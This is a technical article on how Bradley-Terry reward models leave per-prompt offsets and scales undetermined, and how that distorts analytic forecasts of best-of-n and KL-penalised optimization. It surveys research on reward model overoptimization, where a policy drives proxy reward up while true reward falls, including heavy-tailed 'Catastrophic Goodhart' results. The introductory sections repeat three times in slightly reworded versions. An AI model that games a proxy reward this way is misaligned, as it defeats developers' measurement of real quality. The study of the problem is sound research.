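# Prompt-Dependent Offsets and Scales in Bradley-Terry Reward Model Scores

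## Reward scores and the models that predict what optimizing them does

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x,y), meant to rank responses by quality. Developers of language models use this number as a stand-in for human judgment because a training run produces far more text than people could read. The number has no natural zero or unit. A score of 2 can belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another, and a gap of one point can be large for the first prompt and trivial for the second. This affects forecasts of what happens when developers optimize a language model against the scores, if those forecasts are based on the distribution of scores across many prompts.

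Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. RLHF is now part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

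Each record in a preference dataset holds one prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response the annotator chose, so no record compares responses to different prompts. The standard reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns the last hidden state (the network's internal representation of the text) into a single score. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives code for it. Training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a preference is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

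Developers optimize the score, or proxy reward, in place of the true reward, which is the quality the score is meant to represent. To study the gap between the two, researchers need a true reward they can compute, so they use problems with an answer key or substitute a larger reward model for the human. When optimization goes too far, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called this overoptimization and measured how it grows.

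### Two ways to optimize against a score

The simpler way is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt independently from the reference policy (the language model before any optimization), scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. All the optimization comes from this selection, and the language model's weights don't change. As n grows, the selected responses quickly concentrate at the top of the score distribution. At n = 64, nearly half of them come from the top 1% of the reference policy's responses to that prompt.

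The other way is reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. Its usual objective adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Writing π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference policy, training tries to maximize

average of r(x,y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more of its probability on responses that π₀ rarely produces. The weight β is the penalty subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence.

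This objective has an exact solution for each prompt, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. If one response scores a point higher than another, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the other by e (about 2.7) when β = 1 and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. Real training only approximates the tilted policy, and some methods, such as GRPO, also rescale the scores within each group of responses before using them. But tilting is easy to compute on a fixed sample of responses, so researchers often study it in place of a full training run.

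### How far best-of-n moves the policy

To compare the two methods one needs the KL divergence of best-of-n as well. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy can be computed from the order of the scores alone. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), because all the other draws must fall below it. The KL divergence of this density from the uniform one is the integral of n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

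For years papers stated the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound for a language model with finitely many possible responses. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns 1 almost always, and the KL divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, but never exceeds it. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) gave the conditions for equality: there must be infinitely many possible responses, no two responses to a prompt may share a score, and the cumulative distribution of scores for each prompt must be continuous and strictly increasing.

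Text of limited length never fully meets those conditions but can come very close. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no response has probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and responses no likelier than one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats. Responses to an essay prompt are easily that unlikely, but responses to a prompt that calls for "yes" or "no" are not. A researcher who plots results against the formula over a mixed set of prompts therefore assigns the same KL to all of them, even though the policy has moved much less on the short-answer ones.

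### Analytic models of optimization

Sampling thousands of responses per prompt, or running reinforcement learning to the point of collapse, takes a lot of compute. Analytic models of optimization are meant to predict the result beforehand. They use a distribution for the proxy reward and for its error (the difference between proxy and true reward) to predict the true reward as the number of samples n or the KL divergence grows. Their predictions differ mostly because they assume different distributions.

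The oldest choice is a Gaussian for everything. In the version that Gao and colleagues discuss, the proxy is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are Gaussian, then picking a response whose proxy reward lies some distance above the mean yields an expected true reward above its own mean by a fixed share of that distance:

share = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the variances are equal, each point gained on the proxy raises true reward by half a point. Under this model, true reward can never fall, however hard one optimizes the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments, so they concluded that at least part of the error must be of another kind.

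Mroueh proved that if the scores have a sub-Gaussian distribution with parameter σ (roughly, tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ), no policy can raise the average proxy reward by more than σ·√(2·KL). When the scores follow a single Gaussian, exponential tilting reaches this limit exactly and best-of-n comes close. For σ = 1 and n = 16, the limit is 1.92, and best-of-n raises the average by 1.77, the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws.

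In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still model rewards as independent draws from one normal distribution. They derive that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. They tested the dependence on M using proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the human, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variance in the peak gain under both best-of-n and exponential tilting. However, log M without the square root fitted nearly as well in several settings (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy under best-of-n with noiseless labels), so the test is less decisive than those figures suggest.

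Other models also define the proxy reward as true reward plus error, but characterize the error only by its upper tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than every exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that with heavy-tailed error a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true reward stays at the reference policy's level, even under a KL penalty. For best-of-n with a bounded true reward, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found that true reward keeps improving under Gaussian error, levels off under Laplace error, and falls back to its starting mean under heavier tails. Researchers also choose distributions for convenience. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes uniformly distributed rewards when it shows that its own selection method,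 Best-of-Poisson, nearly matches exponential tilting.

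## Reward scores and the models that predict what optimizing them does

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x,y), used to rank responses by quality. Developers of language models use this score as a stand-in for human judgment because a training run produces far more text than people could read. The score has no natural zero or unit. A score of 2 can belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another, and a one-point gap can be large for the first prompt and trivial for the second. These differences matter when someone uses the distribution of scores across many prompts to forecast what happens when developers optimize a language model against those scores.

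Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

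Each record in a preference dataset holds one prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response the annotator chose, so no record compares responses to different prompts. The standard reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns the last hidden state (the network's internal representation of the text) into a single score. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives code for it. Training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another is the logistic function of the first response's score minus the second's.

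The score is the proxy reward, which developers optimize. The true reward is the quality that the score is supposed to measure. To study the gap between them, researchers need a true reward they can compute, so they use problems with an answer key or a larger reward model in place of a human. When optimization goes too far, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) called this overoptimization and measured how it grows.

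### Two ways to optimize against a score

The simpler way is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt independently from the reference policy (the language model before any optimization), scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change, so all the optimization comes from the selection. As n grows, the selected responses quickly concentrate at the top of the score distribution. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% for that prompt.

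Reinforcement learning does change the weights. Its usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Writing π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference policy, training tries to maximize

average of r(x,y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more of its probability on responses that π₀ rarely produces. The weight β is the penalty per nat.

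This objective has an exact solution for each prompt, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. Scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by e, about 2.7, when β = 1, and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. Real training only approximates the tilted policy, and some methods, such as GRPO, also rescale the scores within each group of responses before using them. But tilting is easy to compute on a fixed sample of responses, so researchers often use it instead of a full training run in theory and in experiments.

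### How far best-of-n moves the policy

To compare the two methods one needs the KL divergence of best-of-n as well. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy can be derived from ranks. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), since all the other draws must score lower. The KL divergence of the second density from the first is the integral of n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. The result doesn't depend on the values of the scores, because the derivation uses only their order.

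Many papers stated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound for a language model with finitely many possible responses. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns 1, and the KL divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps rising without limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, worked out the conditions for equality: there must be infinitely many possible responses, no two responses to a prompt may share a score, and the cumulative distribution of scores for each prompt must be continuous and strictly increasing.

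Text of limited length never meets those conditions exactly, but it can come very close. If no response has probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and response probabilities of at most one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats. The formula is usually accurate for essay prompts, but not for prompts that call for "yes" or "no". Researchers who plot results against the formula over a mixed set of prompts assign the same KL to all of them, even though the policy has moved much less on the short-answer ones.

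### Analytic models of optimization

Sampling thousands of responses per prompt, or running reinforcement learning until quality collapses, takes a lot of compute. An analytic model of optimization is meant to predict beforehand how the true reward will change as n or KL grows, given a distribution for the proxy reward and for its error (the difference between proxy and true reward). These models differ mostly in their inputs.

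The simplest choice is a Gaussian for everything. In the version that Gao and colleagues discuss, the proxy is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are Gaussian, then picking a response whose proxy reward lies some distance above the mean yields an expected true reward above its own mean by a fixed share of that distance:

share = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, true reward rises on average by half a point for every point gained on the proxy. Under this model, true reward never falls, however hard one optimizes. It did fall in the experiments, so Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error must be involved.

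Modeling the scores as a single Gaussian also puts a ceiling on the gain in proxy reward. Mroueh proved that if the scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ (roughly, tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ), no policy can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2·KL). Exponentially tilting a Gaussian reaches this ceiling exactly, and best-of-n comes close. For σ = 1 and n = 16, the ceiling is 1.92 and the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77.

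Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, still model rewards as independent draws from a single Gaussian. They derive that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. They tested the dependence on M using proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human. The square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variance in peak gain under both best-of-n and exponential tilting. It would be a mistake to read too much into those figures.

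## Reward scores and the models that predict what optimizing them does

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x,y), used to rank responses by quality. Developers of language models use this score as a stand-in for human judgment because a training run produces far more text than people could read. The score has no natural zero or unit. A score of 2 can belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another, and a one-point gap can be large for the first prompt and trivial for the second. These differences matter when someone uses the distribution of scores across many prompts to forecast what happens when developers optimize a language model against those scores.

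Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of post-training, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

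Each record in a preference dataset contains one prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response the annotator chose, so no record compares responses to different prompts. The standard network, for which Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives code, is a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns the last hidden state (the network's internal representation of the text) into a single score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred to the other is the logistic function of its score minus the other's. Training under this model raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

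The score is the proxy reward, which developers optimize. The true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure. To study the gap between them, researchers need a true reward they can compute, so they use problems with an answer key or use a larger reward model in place of human judgment. When optimization goes too far, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called this overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and measured how it grows.

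### Two ways to optimize against a score

The simpler way is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt independently from the reference policy (the language model before any optimization), scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change, so all the optimization comes from the selection. As n grows, the selected responses quickly concentrate at the top of the score distribution. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at n = 64, about half of them come from the top 1% for that prompt.

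Reinforcement learning does change the weights. Its usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Writing π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference policy, training tries to maximize

average of r(x,y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π₀ rarely produces. The weight β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence.

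This objective has an exact solution for each prompt, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. If one response scores a point higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e (about 2.7) when β = 1, and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. Training only approximates the tilted policy, and some methods, such as GRPO, also rescale the scores within each group of responses first. But tilting is easy to compute on a fixed sample of responses, so researchers often use it in place of a full training run, both in theory and in experiments.

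### How far best-of-n moves the policy

To compare the two methods one needs the KL divergence of best-of-n as well. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation of the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy uses only the order of the scores, so their values don't affect the result. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. The KL divergence between those two densities is the integral of n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

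Many papers stated the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound for a language model with finitely many possible responses. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns 1 almost always, and the KL divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps rising without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the conditions under which equality holds: there must be infinitely many possible responses, no two responses to a prompt may share a score, and the cumulative distribution of scores for each prompt must be continuous and strictly increasing.

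Text of limited length never quite meets those conditions but can come very close. If no response has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and responses no likelier than one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats. The error is usually small for essay prompts, but not for prompts that call for "yes" or "no". A researcher who plots results against the formula over a mixed set of prompts therefore assigns the same KL to all of them, even though the policy has moved much less on the short-answer ones.

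### Analytic models of optimization

Sampling thousands of responses per prompt, or running reinforcement learning until quality collapses, takes a lot of compute. An analytic model of optimization is meant to predict beforehand how the true reward changes as n or KL grows, given a distribution for the proxy reward and for its error (the difference between proxy and true reward). These models differ mostly in their inputs.

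The simplest choice is a Gaussian for everything. In the version that Gao and colleagues discuss, the proxy is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are Gaussian, then picking a response whose proxy reward lies some distance above the mean yields an expected true reward above its own mean by a fixed share of that distance:

share = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, true reward rises by half a point for every point gained on the proxy. Under this model, true reward never falls, however hard one optimizes the proxy. It did fall in the experiments, so the noise must have had a different distribution or there must have been another kind of error.

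A single Gaussian also bounds the gain in proxy reward. Mroueh proved that if the scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ (roughly, tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ), no policy can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2·KL). Exponentially tilting a Gaussian reaches this bound. Best-of-n comes close. For σ = 1 and n = 16, the bound is 1.92, and the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77.

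Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, still model rewards as independent draws from one normal distribution. They derive that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. They tested the dependence on M using proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the human. The square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variance in peak gain under both best-of-n and exponential tilting. For the smallest proxy, though, log M without the square root fit about as well (99.0% against 99.2% under best-of-n with noiseless labels), so a good fit is only weak evidence for the Gaussian assumption.

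Other models also treat the proxy reward as the sum of true reward and error, but consider only the error's upper tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than every exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that with heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true reward stays near the reference policy's level. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues found that true reward keeps improving under Gaussian error, levels off under Laplace error, and falls back to its starting mean under heavier tails. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes uniformly distributed rewards for convenience, to show that its own selection method, Best-of-Poisson, nearly matches exponential tilting.

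One can also skip the distribution and fit a curve to measured results. Gao and colleagues did this with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward, they arrived at two curves:

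best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or n of roughly 150. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula is probably inaccurate near that point.

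Both forms came from trial and error. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 and found that it still fit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning form also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The weakness of the curves is that a and b have no known connection to anything measurable from a histogram of scores, so estimating them requires running the optimization first.

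### One distribution for each prompt

A model that starts from a distribution of scores has a different problem, because each prompt has its own distribution. For prompt x, the reference policy's responses have a mean score mu(x), the offset, and a standard deviation s(x), the scale. The theory tends to omit this variation. Mroueh begins with a separate score distribution for each prompt, but states the upper bound on gains with a single σ and omits the prompt from the notation. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a prompt only determines which responses are admissible, and rewards for all responses come from the same Gaussian.

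In a simple example with two prompts, the scores for responses to each are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but the mean is −3 for prompt A and +3 for prompt B. A histogram that combines equal numbers of scores from each prompt has two humps. The combined mean is 0, where there are hardly any scores, and the combined standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16.

Best-of-16 sampling selects among responses to the same prompt, so it raises the expected score from −3 to −1.23 on A and from +3 to +4.77 on B, a gain of 1.77 on both. Fitting one Gaussian to the histogram would predict a gain of 1.77 × 3.16, or 5.6. A fit that keeps the histogram's two humps still predicts too large a gain, about 4.4, because the best of 16 draws from the pooled scores is nearly always a response to B, which can't be used to answer A.

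The pooled model underestimates the gain in true reward. Suppose that within each prompt half of the score variance is true reward and half is noise, and that the two prompts have the same average true reward, so the six-point gap between their average scores doesn't reflect a difference in true reward. Then about 0.88 of the 1.77 gain in score is a gain in true reward. In the pooled data, true reward accounts for only 0.5 of the total variance of 10, or 5%, so the model predicts a true gain of 5% of 5.6, or 0.28. This is too low by a factor of about three, the same factor by which the model overstates the proxy gain.

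Shifting all scores by one constant leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores this way so that the initial policy's average score was 0, which makes different reward models comparable. Their fitted curves avoid the problem of differing prompts because they describe average gains directly, though the coefficients a and b then depend on the mix of prompts.

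Score distributions for real prompts also differ in shape. Aouad and colleagues checked their Gaussian assumption on four prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. All four distributions of gold scores were left-skewed, with skewness from −0.75 to −0.22 (a Gaussian has zero). In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scored 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and estimated a tail index for each prompt. Their scores are bounded between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy" to mean that many responses score near the maximum, which differs from the definition given above. By their measure, the prompts ranged from light-tailed to heavy-tailed under a single reward model, and they concluded that no fixed selection rule suits them all.

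## What pairwise training fixes and what it leaves free

Responses to one prompt can differ in quality more than responses to another, so some of the variation in offsets and scales reflects real differences in quality. The rest comes from parts of the score that the training loss doesn't determine. A histogram mixes the two, but we can identify the undetermined parts from the loss function.

### The prompt constant cancels

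Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Training looks for the network weights that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Maximizing a product of probabilities is the same as minimizing the sum of their negative logarithms, so each pair contributes

loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)),

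where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected.

If we add to every score a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt, the difference becomes r(x,y⁺) + c(x) − r(x,y⁻) − c(x), and c(x) cancels. This holds for every pair in the dataset and for any function c.

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2.0 and 0.5 to two responses to one prompt, and −3.0 and −4.5 to two responses to another. The gap is 1.5 for both prompts, so in each case the higher-scoring response has a 0.82 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose it. Adding 5 to both scores for the second prompt would make them match the first prompt's scores without changing the loss. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) calls the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason.

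Prompt-dependent offsets can change a pooled histogram by any amount. If a reward model's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within every prompt, adding a separate random constant with standard deviation 3 to each prompt's scores raises the between-prompt share of variance from 0 to 90%. Validation loss, pairwise accuracy and the ranking of responses to each prompt do not change, so good performance on held-out preference pairs is no evidence about the shape of the pooled distribution.

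In practice, the offsets are side effects of initialization and of learning the gaps. The loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by equal amounts, so if each score were a separate parameter, the midpoint of a pair would never move from its starting value. But in a network the two responses share weights, so an update that widens one gap usually also shifts the midpoint and the scores for other prompts. Measurements still find structure in these offsets.

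### The comparison graph

Statisticians describe the same freedom with a graph that has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that someone has compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states that if the graph is connected, one linear constraint, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, is enough to determine all the scores. If the graph has several connected components, each has its own free constant and needs its own constraint.

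In public leaderboards that rank language models, the items are the models and the comparison graph is connected, so only one constant is free. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one such leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, the items are responses, each tied to its prompt, and every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. No chain of comparisons links different prompts, so there are at least as many free constants as prompts.

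Annotators typically compare each response only once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, and each pair forms its own component of the comparison graph. If a dataset has two pairs for one prompt, with four different responses, the comparisons alone don't determine whether the first pair is better than the second. Collecting several responses per prompt and comparing them all removes this problem within the prompt, but it also makes the model more restrictive. Four responses have six pairwise preference probabilities, and the model has only three independent score gaps to fit them with. It also can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

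A reward model can still rank responses that no comparison links, because it computes the score from the text. Sun and colleagues treat this as a regression version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the score is a function of features. The data determine the weight of a feature that differs between responses to the same prompt, such as a factual error, and the network can apply that weight to every prompt. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic or language, is the same for both responses and cancels out of the score difference, so the comparisons don't determine its weight.

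An offset can therefore carry some real information. If the reference policy makes more factual errors on one prompt than on another, the learned penalty for errors lowers the first prompt's mean score. But the prompt-only features also shift the mean, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

A dataset can have the same gap even with a very large number of comparisons. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) train reward models on web text without annotators. They split each passage into a prompt and its continuation. In a batch of B passages, the true continuation is the chosen response to each prompt, and the other B − 1 continuations are rejected responses. Every continuation appears under every prompt, which gives B(B − 1) comparisons. But each comparison is between two continuations of the same prompt, so the graph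 has B separate components, each with its own free constant.

### Equivalent rewards and direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt: r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x). Equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities. They also lead to the same optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, because adding f(x) to the reward in the exponential tilt multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Best-of-n selection doesn't change either, since adding a constant to all n scores doesn't change which is highest.

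The offset added to a prompt's scores doesn't change the policy that ideal optimization would produce for that prompt. In actual training, however, a large offset makes the policy gradient noisier. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects reduced this noise by subtracting the score of a human-written response to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the quantity

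r̂(x,y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

as the reward and puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss. Each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of this form. It is the one for which the average of exp(r̂(x,y)/β) over the reference policy's responses equals 1, because the probabilities under π must sum to 1. To get there from any other member r, one subtracts β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β).

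This removes the free constant, but the mean score still varies by prompt. The mean of r̂ under the reference policy is −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is zero only if the policy matches the reference on that prompt. If the scores for a prompt are Gaussian with standard deviation s(x), the mean is −s(x)²/(2β). With β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a mean of −1.25, and a standard deviation of 1 gives −5. Someone who pools DPO's implicit rewards across prompts would therefore find a broad spread of prompt means that comes entirely from differences in scale.

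### Scale and labeller noise

Multiplying the scores does change the loss. Doubling scores of 2.0 and 0.5 widens the gap from 1.5 to 3 and raises the predicted preference probability from 0.82 to 0.95. If annotators choose the first response 82% of the time, the average loss rises from 0.48 to 0.60. Halving the original gap to 0.75 also raises the loss, to 0.52. With enough labels, the gap that minimizes the average loss is the log-odds of the annotators' choice, which is 1.5 for a choice rate of 82%.

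A score gap therefore has a unit, but the unit is labeller noise rather than quality. Suppose each response has a true utility u(x,y), and an annotator compares the two utilities after adding a random error to each. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale tau(x), then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ([u(x,y₁) − u(x,y₂)] / tau(x)).

The score that fits these choices is u(x,y)/tau(x) + c(x), where u is utility, tau is the noise level, and c is an arbitrary offset for each prompt. When two responses differ in utility by 1, their scores differ by 2 if tau = 0.5, and annotators pick the better response 88% of the time. If tau = 2, the scores differ by 0.5 and annotators pick the better response 62% of the time. Doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every choice probability the same, so more pairwise labels cannot separate the scale of the utilities from the noise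 level.

A small s(x) can thus mean that the responses are about equally good or that people disagree about them. Each reader may see large differences in quality among poems written for the same request, yet the poems can still get closely spaced scores because readers want different things. The usual derivation, as Sun and colleagues state it, avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the difference between an annotator's two errors follows a standard logistic distribution for all prompts and responses, which amounts to setting tau to 1 everywhere. They add that the noise constants can be absorbed into the utilities. This doesn't affect the ranking of responses to one prompt, but it makes scales hard to compare across prompts.

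The confound carries over to optimization with a KL penalty. Exponential tilting reweights the policy by exp(r/β), which for a given prompt is proportional to exp(u/(tau(x)·β)). Measured in utility, the penalty weight is therefore β·tau(x). Using one β for all prompts makes the penalty four times as heavy on a prompt with tau = 2 as on one with tau = 0.5, so the policy moves least where annotators were least consistent. The developer who set β didn't choose this variation, though it may be sensible.

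Economists face the same problem in logit models of consumer choice, where the estimated weight on an attribute such as price is the consumer's actual weight divided by the scale of the random part of their choices. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, warned that two datasets can give different estimates just because one is noisier. They proposed first testing whether the two sets of estimates differ only by a common factor. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, apply the idea to individuals. If one consumer's weights are all larger than another's by the same factor, the only difference is that the first consumer's choices are less random.

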